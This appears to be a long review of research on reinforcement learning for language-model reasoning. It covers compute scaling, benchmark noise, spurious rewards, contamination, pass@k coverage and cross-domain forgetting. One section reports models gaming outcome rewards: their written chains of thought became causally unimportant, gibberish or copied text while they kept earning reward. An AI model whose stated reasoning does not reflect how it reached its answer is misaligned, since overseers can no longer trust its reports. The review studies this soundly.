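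Shen and colleagues then used their law to estimate the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for combinations they hadn't trained, with total budgets of up to $10^{21}$ FLOPs. The estimated share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. Within the pretraining budget, the best balance between model size and data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule, the standard guide for that balance. For pass@16, adding compute to pretraining often helped more than adding it to reinforcement learning.

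These percentages measure compute in operations rather than GPU time. Reinforcement learning generates responses one token at a time, which usually uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, so a developer who pays by the hour may prefer a different split between the two. The straight-line fits also broke down on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to their limit.

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 copies from different points in pretraining, from 10 billion tokens onwards, and gave each the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm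 of the number of pretraining tokens.

This check makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess, but all 14 copies came from one model trained on one mixture of text. Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-3B showed how much the kind of pretraining data matters, and the loss can't be compared fairly between models tested on different text. The check also used only one model size, so it is stronger evidence for forecasting from loss than for the recommended split.

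### Do larger models gain more?

In the ScaleRL experiments, Scout had a ceiling of 0.71, compared with 0.61 to 0.645 for the 8B model. It passed the 8B model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This is strong evidence for using a larger model when one is already available, but the comparison excludes the compute used for pretraining.

Tang and colleagues similarly compared their trillion-parameter and 104-billion-parameter models, using the same training settings for both. The table gives pass@1 after the first reinforcement-learning stage.

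| Benchmark | 104B model (%) | 1T model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.2 | 89.1 | 17.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 19.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3 | 84.2 | 18.9 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 55.2 | 76.7 | 21.5 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 54.8 | 75.8 | 21.0 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 50.3 | 66.2 | 15.9 |

The larger model scored far higher on every test, even though it had trained for fewer steps. Tang and colleagues say the gap widens on harder benchmarks. The gap is slightly wider on the two 2025 HMMT contests, but narrowest on HMMT February 2026, where both models scored lowest.

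Tang and colleagues also conclude that the larger model learns more efficiently, which is true per training step but may not be true per unit of compute. The larger model uses about 8.5 times as many parameters for each token, and so proportionally more compute. If the two models' responses were equally long, the larger model's 3,600 steps took about six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The smaller model might have caught up a little with six times the training, but it would have had to gain 18 points on AIME 2024 to close the gap, and the training curves show the larger model improving faster throughout.

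### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek has published more about its training compute than most developers. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% as much. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the base model's pretraining compute. Including the compute used to train R1 and create its SFT data brings the share to 5.5%.

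For DeepSeek-V3.2, which followed in late 2025, post-training (everything after pretraining) cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. Reinforcement learning was the main reason for the increase, but the figure also includes other kinds of training, so the share for reinforcement learning alone could be lower.

This is still below the 20% to 28% that the chess study recommends, but that range may not apply to DeepSeek. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is some 3,000 times the largest budget in the chess forecasts. Language models also have to learn far more from pretraining than how to solve one type of puzzle.

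Other leading companies disclose less. Khatri and colleagues, citing announcements from OpenAI and xAI, report that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The starting amounts are unknown, so we can't tell from these increases what share of training went to reinforcement learning.

Meta published curves for Muse Spark without saying how many GPU-hours they represent. *Life After Llama*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said, without giving a figure, that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

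A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total only while reinforcement learning is a small part of it. Suppose a developer starts with R1-Zero's ratio, where reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and keeps pretraining the same. A tenfold increase brings reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute and raises total compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase brings it to 375% and makes the total about three and a half times as large. Under a log-linear law, both increases produce the same improvement, but under the S-shaped law, the second may produce much less.

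## Checking that a reported gain is real

Forecasts about reinforcement learning and claims for new methods both depend on benchmark scores, which can rise without the model reasoning any better. A reader can check whether a gain is larger than the noise, whether the researchers measured the starting model fairly, whether a useless reward would have raised the score as much, whether the model had already seen the test, and whether its written reasoning affects its answers.

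### How much of a gain is noise

A year's AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model scores 50% in a single run, the standard error (the typical distance between this score and what the model would average over endless similar problems) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}}=0.091$$

or about 9 points. This error has two sources. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and researchers sample $k$ answers to each of $n$ problems, then

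$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right]$$

The first term is luck in which problems the exam contains, and the second is luck in sampling the answers. Suppose a model always solves ten of the problems, never solves another ten, and solves the rest half the time. Its standard errors, in points, are:

| Answers per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Total |
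|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Averaging over 64 samples nearly removes the sampling error, but not the error from having only 30 problems on the exam. Some of that error cancels when two models are compared on the same exam, as long as the same problems are hard for both. Averaging doesn't help with a leaked problem or a bad prompt, which affects every sample. It also doesn't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model.

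Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At a score of 50%, the larger sample reduces the standard error from 8.3 percentage points to 2.2.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the software's random choices. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

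They then retested published models under the same set-up, running each model ten times on each AIME. The table shows some of the models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
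| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested ten such models, nine built on the 1.5B model and one on the 7B, and judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly. Two of the others were trained mainly to shorten their answers. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant gain.

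The verdict is a little strict, because single runs of these models typically differ by about 5 points but an average of ten runs has a standard error of only about 1.6. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, and FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is 2.3 times. Some of the rejected gains may therefore be real, although with so many comparisons, a few large differences will appear by luck.

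### Weak baselines and answer formats

A gain also looks bigger if the base model's score is measured too low. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 8.6% to 24.0% on AIME 2024. In the retest, the base model scored 20.7% and the trained one 22.7%. The trained model's score barely changed between the two tests, but the gain shrank from about 15 points to 2. The training did help on MATH-500, where the score rose from 64.3% to 76.9% in the retest.

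Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baseline scores in seven widely shared papers against official or standardised results. Most of the papers substantially understated the starting model's score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the reported gains without training.

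Answer extraction can create an apparent gain even when the answers don't change. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning both chose option B, which was correct. The base model wrote its choice in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box, so a program that reads only boxed answers marked the base model wrong. Over 500 science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that reads either form.

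Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 after accounting for format, which therefore explained 82% of it. When language models read the responses instead, format explained 77%. Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the extraction programs on benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% figure can't be used to correct published results. On a 32B pair trained with another recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain. Anyone who has the saved outputs can run the same check with little compute and no retraining.

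Token limits can create a false gain too. Suppose a model would solve half of a benchmark, but a limit of 4,000 tokens cuts off a fifth of those solutions, so it scores 40%. Training that only taught it to write more briefly could raise the score to 50%. A generous limit can instead favor a method that lengthens the reasoning, such as the PayPal team's credit method, which nearly tripled the average answer length. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy by different amounts for different models and benchmarks.

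### Random rewards that raise scores

Even a gain over a fair baseline doesn't show that the reward taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately bad rewards. One was given for any answer in a box, one only for matching a particular wrong answer, and one at random.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
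|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards clearly worked better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from the bad rewards or got worse.

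Rewarding responses by coin toss should have no effect on average, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a correct response is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping introduces a bias. The upper limit never restricts a token that is already very likely, but the lower limit can. For example, if a token starts at a probability of 0.9, updates stop pushing it down once it falls below 0.72. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which reinforces the model's existing behaviour. The first version of the paper offered this as a hypothesis, and the February 2026 revision makes it the main explanation.

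Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of a solution, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the total gain, so other changes must have contributed. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

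When the researchers turned clipping off, training with random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. Some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. This supports their explanation, but Gupta and Joshi, who consider the question open, describe another possible explanation: the clipping effect is too small to matter, and random rewards work because strong models produce few wrong answers to reinforce.

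### Whether the model had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test problems, which would be a simpler explanation for the pattern. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
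| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, while Llama answered 2.4%. The comparison with Llama matters because some endings are easy to guess. When given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama completed 10% of the problems and Qwen completed 17%.

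Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic expressions, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and inverted rewards quickly damaged it. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, explains the success of bad rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, hypothesising that training with bad rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

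The completion test is strong evidence of contamination. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination causes the gains. Long decimal calculations are new to the model, but they are also a different kind of task from MATH problems, so habits that help with one may not help with the other.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the questions it used for reinforcement learning don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. But Wu and colleagues' evidence is about the test, and the paper accepts that Qwen may have seen MATH-500.

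Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a better reply in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used OLMo-2-7B because the Allen Institute publishes copies of it from throughout its training. They trained two copies, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. Each row of the table averages 16 runs.

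| Source of the responses | Earlier copy's gain (points) | Later copy's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from the same data, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains either. But luck had a large effect on the averages. In the top row, one run took the later copy from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. All 16 runs together gained about 72 points, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. The gains in the bottom row were spread across more runs.

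In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have drawn out an ability the model already had. The effect therefore doesn't require contamination, though contamination is still a good reason to distrust Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500.

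### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Training on any one of many other problems also raised the score, usually by around 30 points.

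One of the most effective training problems is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except the final cube root. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7. Within 100 training steps the policy gave the stored answer almost every time, yet its test benchmark scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps.

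The researchers' own controls explain much of the gain:

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Sail problem placed in the prompt, no training | 59.0 |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4 |
| Sail problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4 |
| Sail problem, reward for the stored answer | 72.8 |

A reward that ignored correctness produced 29 of the 37 points. Unlike in Lyu's example, training did more than move the model's answers into a box. A second language model, told to ignore the box, also found only 35.8% of the untrained model's responses correct. Some of those responses had broken down into repetition without reaching an answer, so training partly taught the model to finish.

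On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail problem in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, while training on it raised the score to 79.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 5 points from the same training. Wang and colleagues also reported whichever checkpoint (saved copy of the model) had the best average on the test benchmarks, which inflates the reported score. If ten equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. The results still show that a large gain may depend very little on what the model learns from the training problems.

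*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method with a specially written problem that combines several subjects. It reports better results than training on larger datasets, including in physics, chemistry and biology. Prompting and format-only controls would matter there for the same reasons.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A real gain in accuracy doesn't show that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one *Spurious Rewards* example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a program to find a distance and then gives the correct "output", 10.816653826391969, even though no program ran. In the one-problem experiment, the model eventually filled its reasoning about the sail with multilingual gibberish and kept earning the reward.

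Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this kind of separation occurs. Their first test, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain of thought short at each token and makes the model answer immediately:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the chain, $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the chain, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second, CIR is 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

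The second test, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), checks whether someone else could follow the chain. GPT-4o-mini is given the chain with the answer deleted and works out the answer twice, once with the question and once from the chain alone. The chain passes if the two answers match.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In a similar run on a number-placement puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's chain of thought became the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

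Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, to check whether the reasoning was needed. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, direct answering was as accurate as reasoning or slightly more so. Where either measure was high, models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. The decline therefore seems to occur mostly on tasks that the model can learn to answer without writing out its reasoning.

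The opposite happened on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The main experiments used models of up to 7B parameters and allowed at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the rates may be quite different for large models that reason at length. Still, the experiments show that accuracy can improve while the written reasoning becomes less informative.

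On eight tasks with almost no useful reasoning, adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning, with 64 worked examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, raised CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A high score on either test still doesn't prove that every step is sound, since both use only the final answer.

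### Controls to ask for

- **Several seeds.** On a small exam, ask for at least ten evaluation runs with their spread, and for more than one training run. The researchers should choose the checkpoint without looking at the test scores.
- **Fresh problems.** These should be newer than the starting model's training data, or newly generated. A second answer extractor should give a similar gain.
- **Several model families.** At least one should be from outside Qwen. A random or format-only reward on the same models shows how much of the gain comes without correct answers.
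- **Equal token budgets.** The starting and trained models need the same maximum response length and number of samples, with a limit high enough not to cut off either one. Each should also have the prompt that suits it best, and the report should give average response lengths.

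## Does the training add new abilities or make old ones reliable?

A gain that passes these checks may mean that the trained model solves problems the base model could not, or that it more reliably solves problems the base model already solved occasionally. The answer affects how developers should use their compute, because if training only improves reliability, new abilities have to come from pretraining or from a stronger teacher model.

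### Turning the question into a test

It is hard to define which problems are out of a language model's reach, because the model gives almost every possible response some probability above zero. Researchers therefore fix a number of attempts, k, and measure the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. This share is called pass@k, or coverage. If training adds abilities, pass@k should rise even when k is large. If it only improves reliability, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls.

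Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, and the trained model with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt, the trained model is right about eight times as often as the base model. With 18 or more attempts, the base model does better, because it sometimes solves the second problem and the trained model never does.

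Failed attempts can't prove that a model's chance of solving a problem is zero. After 1,024 failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 0.3%. If the trained model's chance on the second problem were 0.001 instead of 0, its pass@256 would be 0.61, and with enough attempts it would solve both problems. So whether a problem counts as "new" or "lost" depends on the number of attempts.

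### The case against new abilities, and two replies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this test central to the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their trained models did better than the base models at small k, but at large k the base models caught up and often overtook them. They also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a given model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as being that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write.

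One reply is that training has to go on longer. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that coverage grew under prolonged reinforcement learning. The gains were largest where the base model's coverage was low, as Cheng and colleagues also found. This makes sense, because if the base model already solves 95% of a benchmark's problems within k attempts, coverage can fall much further than it can rise. But length can't be the whole explanation, because some long runs lose coverage.

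The other reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, it would have a 99% chance within 16 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, which uses four options, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen base model answered 37% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and 100% within 1,024. After training, the figures were 46% and 97.5%. A trained model that always picks the same wrong option has lower coverage than one that guesses, but it hasn't lost any ability to reason.

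In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore required the reasoning to be correct as well as the answer. The rollout for 17 × 24 whose two mistakes cancelled out would count under pass@k but not under their measure. If a model gets the right answer 2% of the time, but only a tenth of those responses contain correct reasoning, its pass@256 falls from 99% to 40% under the stricter rule. Requiring correct reasoning can thus change how a trained model compares with its base model.

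The stricter measure can also mislead, because whatever judges the reasoning makes errors, and these accumulate over many attempts. If a model guesses the right answer 2% of the time and the judge wrongly approves one in twenty of those guesses, there is a 64% chance that the judge will approve at least one within 1,024 attempts. Programming and planning tasks give clearer evidence, since a model is very unlikely to guess a whole working program or plan.

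### Why training loses problems the base model could solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through a training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per question. They then gave both the base and trained models 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The base model solved 711 of these at least once and never solved the other 265.

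| Change after 20 epochs | Problems | Solved at least twice by the model that could solve them | Solved at least five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly solved | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| No longer solved | 152 | 91 | 32 |

Many of these changes could be luck. If training hadn't changed a model's chance of solving a problem, a single correct answer would be as likely to come before training as after it. Five correct answers would all come after training only about 3% of the time. More than half of the newly solved problems were answered correctly only once, so they are weak evidence of new ability. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were four times as many losses.

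The gains also came early. At epoch 2, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed, but only 38 at the end. On two of the benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average accuracy (pass@1) rose from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last three-quarters of the run (epochs 5 to 20), while coverage (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues explain this by asking how much a problem can still add to pass@k. If the policy solves it with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

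$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

When k is 256, this rate is 256 at $p=0$ and about $4\times10^{-13}$ at $p=1/8$. So once one rollout in eight succeeds, more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. The training still concentrates probability on solutions the policy already prefers, which can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. By the end of the run, at least seven of eight rollouts succeeded on 64% of the training questions, up from 16%.

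Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a question's true success rate. Allowing for this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues estimate that a question with no successes still matters about 30 times as much to pass@256 as a question with one. They therefore tried training only on questions where all eight rollouts failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these questions, but their update rule penalises wrong answers even when all eight are wrong, which pushes the policy away from answers it has already produced. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

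Their final method weights each question by its estimated value and skips those that the policy solves at least half the time. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3% for the base model, 46.7% after GRPO and 63.3% with the new method, a gain of three problems over the base model. On the other three benchmarks, the new method was within half a point of the base model, so the results are better evidence that it prevents losses than that it adds abilities. Its pass@1 was also 1 to 2.5 points below GRPO's on three of the four benchmarks.

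Stopping training early is a simpler option. With a related update rule, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised OlympiadBench pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%. However, it also lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. All these results come from one 7B model and one run per method, so the best stopping point could be quite different in other setups.

### Early growth in a trillion-parameter model

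Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during the first reinforcement-learning stage of their Ring models. It rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which training brings out abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, followed by a sharpening phase, in which the model learns to use them consistently.

The early growth in coverage fits the overtraining results, where most of the new solutions also appeared in the first few epochs. But coverage could also rise early because the model learns to finish its responses and state its answers clearly. The levelling off is ambiguous too, since pass@1024 also stops rising when almost every problem has at least one correct attempt.

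Tang and colleagues go further and call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning can't exceed. Their curve doesn't test this claim, because it shows only that coverage stopped growing in one run with one set of problems. Still, a model plausibly can't use a theorem it has never encountered and can't work out for itself.

### What changes inside a chess policy

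In chess, researchers can examine a model's policy directly instead of counting successes, because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability that their models gave to each legal move by averaging over 128 sampled chains of thought per puzzle.

They first tested whether reinforcement learning simply exaggerates existing preferences. If it did, the new probability of each move $a$ in position $s$ would follow from the old one by a single power:

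$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=2$, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely option becomes more likely, and the order never changes. On average the policy became sharper in this way, but the formula fitted only moderately well, and the best value of $\alpha$ varied a lot between positions.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, which the power formula can't do because it keeps the moves in the same order of probability. But on these puzzles, training also more often strengthened a wrong first choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 barely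 moved for the larger models.

The promoted moves are good evidence that training does more than sharpen, but the earlier model may already have been able to produce them, because a move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The comparison also starts from the model after SFT, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add if applied directly to a base model.

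After training, the models considered more alternative moves in their chains of thought and chose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

### A little help from a teacher

If the policy never solves a problem, ordinary GRPO has nothing to reinforce. To address this, Cai and colleagues gave the policy up to 256 attempts at every training problem in each of three rounds and selected 20 to 43 problems that it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the researchers trained the policy on them with SFT before GRPO. They also matched the difficulty of the GRPO problems to the policy's current ability.

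Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. The five base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, where each case is one model on one problem. The trained models solved 226 of these cases and failed in 38 that the base models had solved. In the overtraining study, newly failed problems outnumbered newly solved ones.

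However, some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned from a later version of R1, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's earlier distilled 7B model solved 55.5% with one attempt. A short response limit or faulty answer extraction could cause such a low score, in which case some of the "new" solutions may only show that the model learned to finish within the limit. The trained models' pass@1 scores may also be unreliable. One table lists Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 after training as 63.9%, but another lists it as 46.1% and gives 63.9% as the pass@2.

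Even if the gain is real, reinforcement learning may not have produced it alone. The new solutions came from the teacher, and the results don't include a model given the teacher's examples without the GRPO stage. The method is a practical way to extend a model's coverage when a suitable teacher exists, but it can't be used to test what trial and error achieves without a teacher.

### Transfer and forgetting across subjects

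Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, made the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They also trained a second Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned both starting models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

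The table gives scores in percent for the models trained only on mathematics. ACPBench tests planning, ToolUse tests whether the model calls software tools correctly, and HaluEval tests whether it can tell if a given answer contains false information.

| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma start | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 48.7 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
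| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on only four. The same training data improved Qwen's planning and Gemma's tool use, but hurt Qwen's tool use and Gemma's planning. All the trained models, including those with SFT, got worse at following instructions and scored lower on two safety tests. A developer who trains on mathematics therefore can't assume that other abilities will improve, or even stay the same.

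SFT caused more forgetting, although it raised Qwen's mathematics scores much further. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 outside tests, and Qwen's fell on ten. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen lost less because its teacher came from the same family and reasoned in a similar way.

Some of this forgetting comes from how the model presents its answers rather than from lost knowledge. HaluEval questions need a yes or no answer, so random guessing would get about half of them right, and a score of zero must come mainly from failing to answer in the expected form. In one ToolUse example, the Qwen model still made the correct call after reinforcement learning, but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, and the checker marked the response wrong. Other errors are real, as in one HaluEval question where the trained model accepted the claim that a modern women's magazine had started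 before a magazine that the background text dated to the 1840s.

### Coverage that moves both ways

The researchers then sampled 1,024 responses to each problem in six benchmarks. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model must direct coloured boxes to their targets. The arrows show the change from before to after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
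|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
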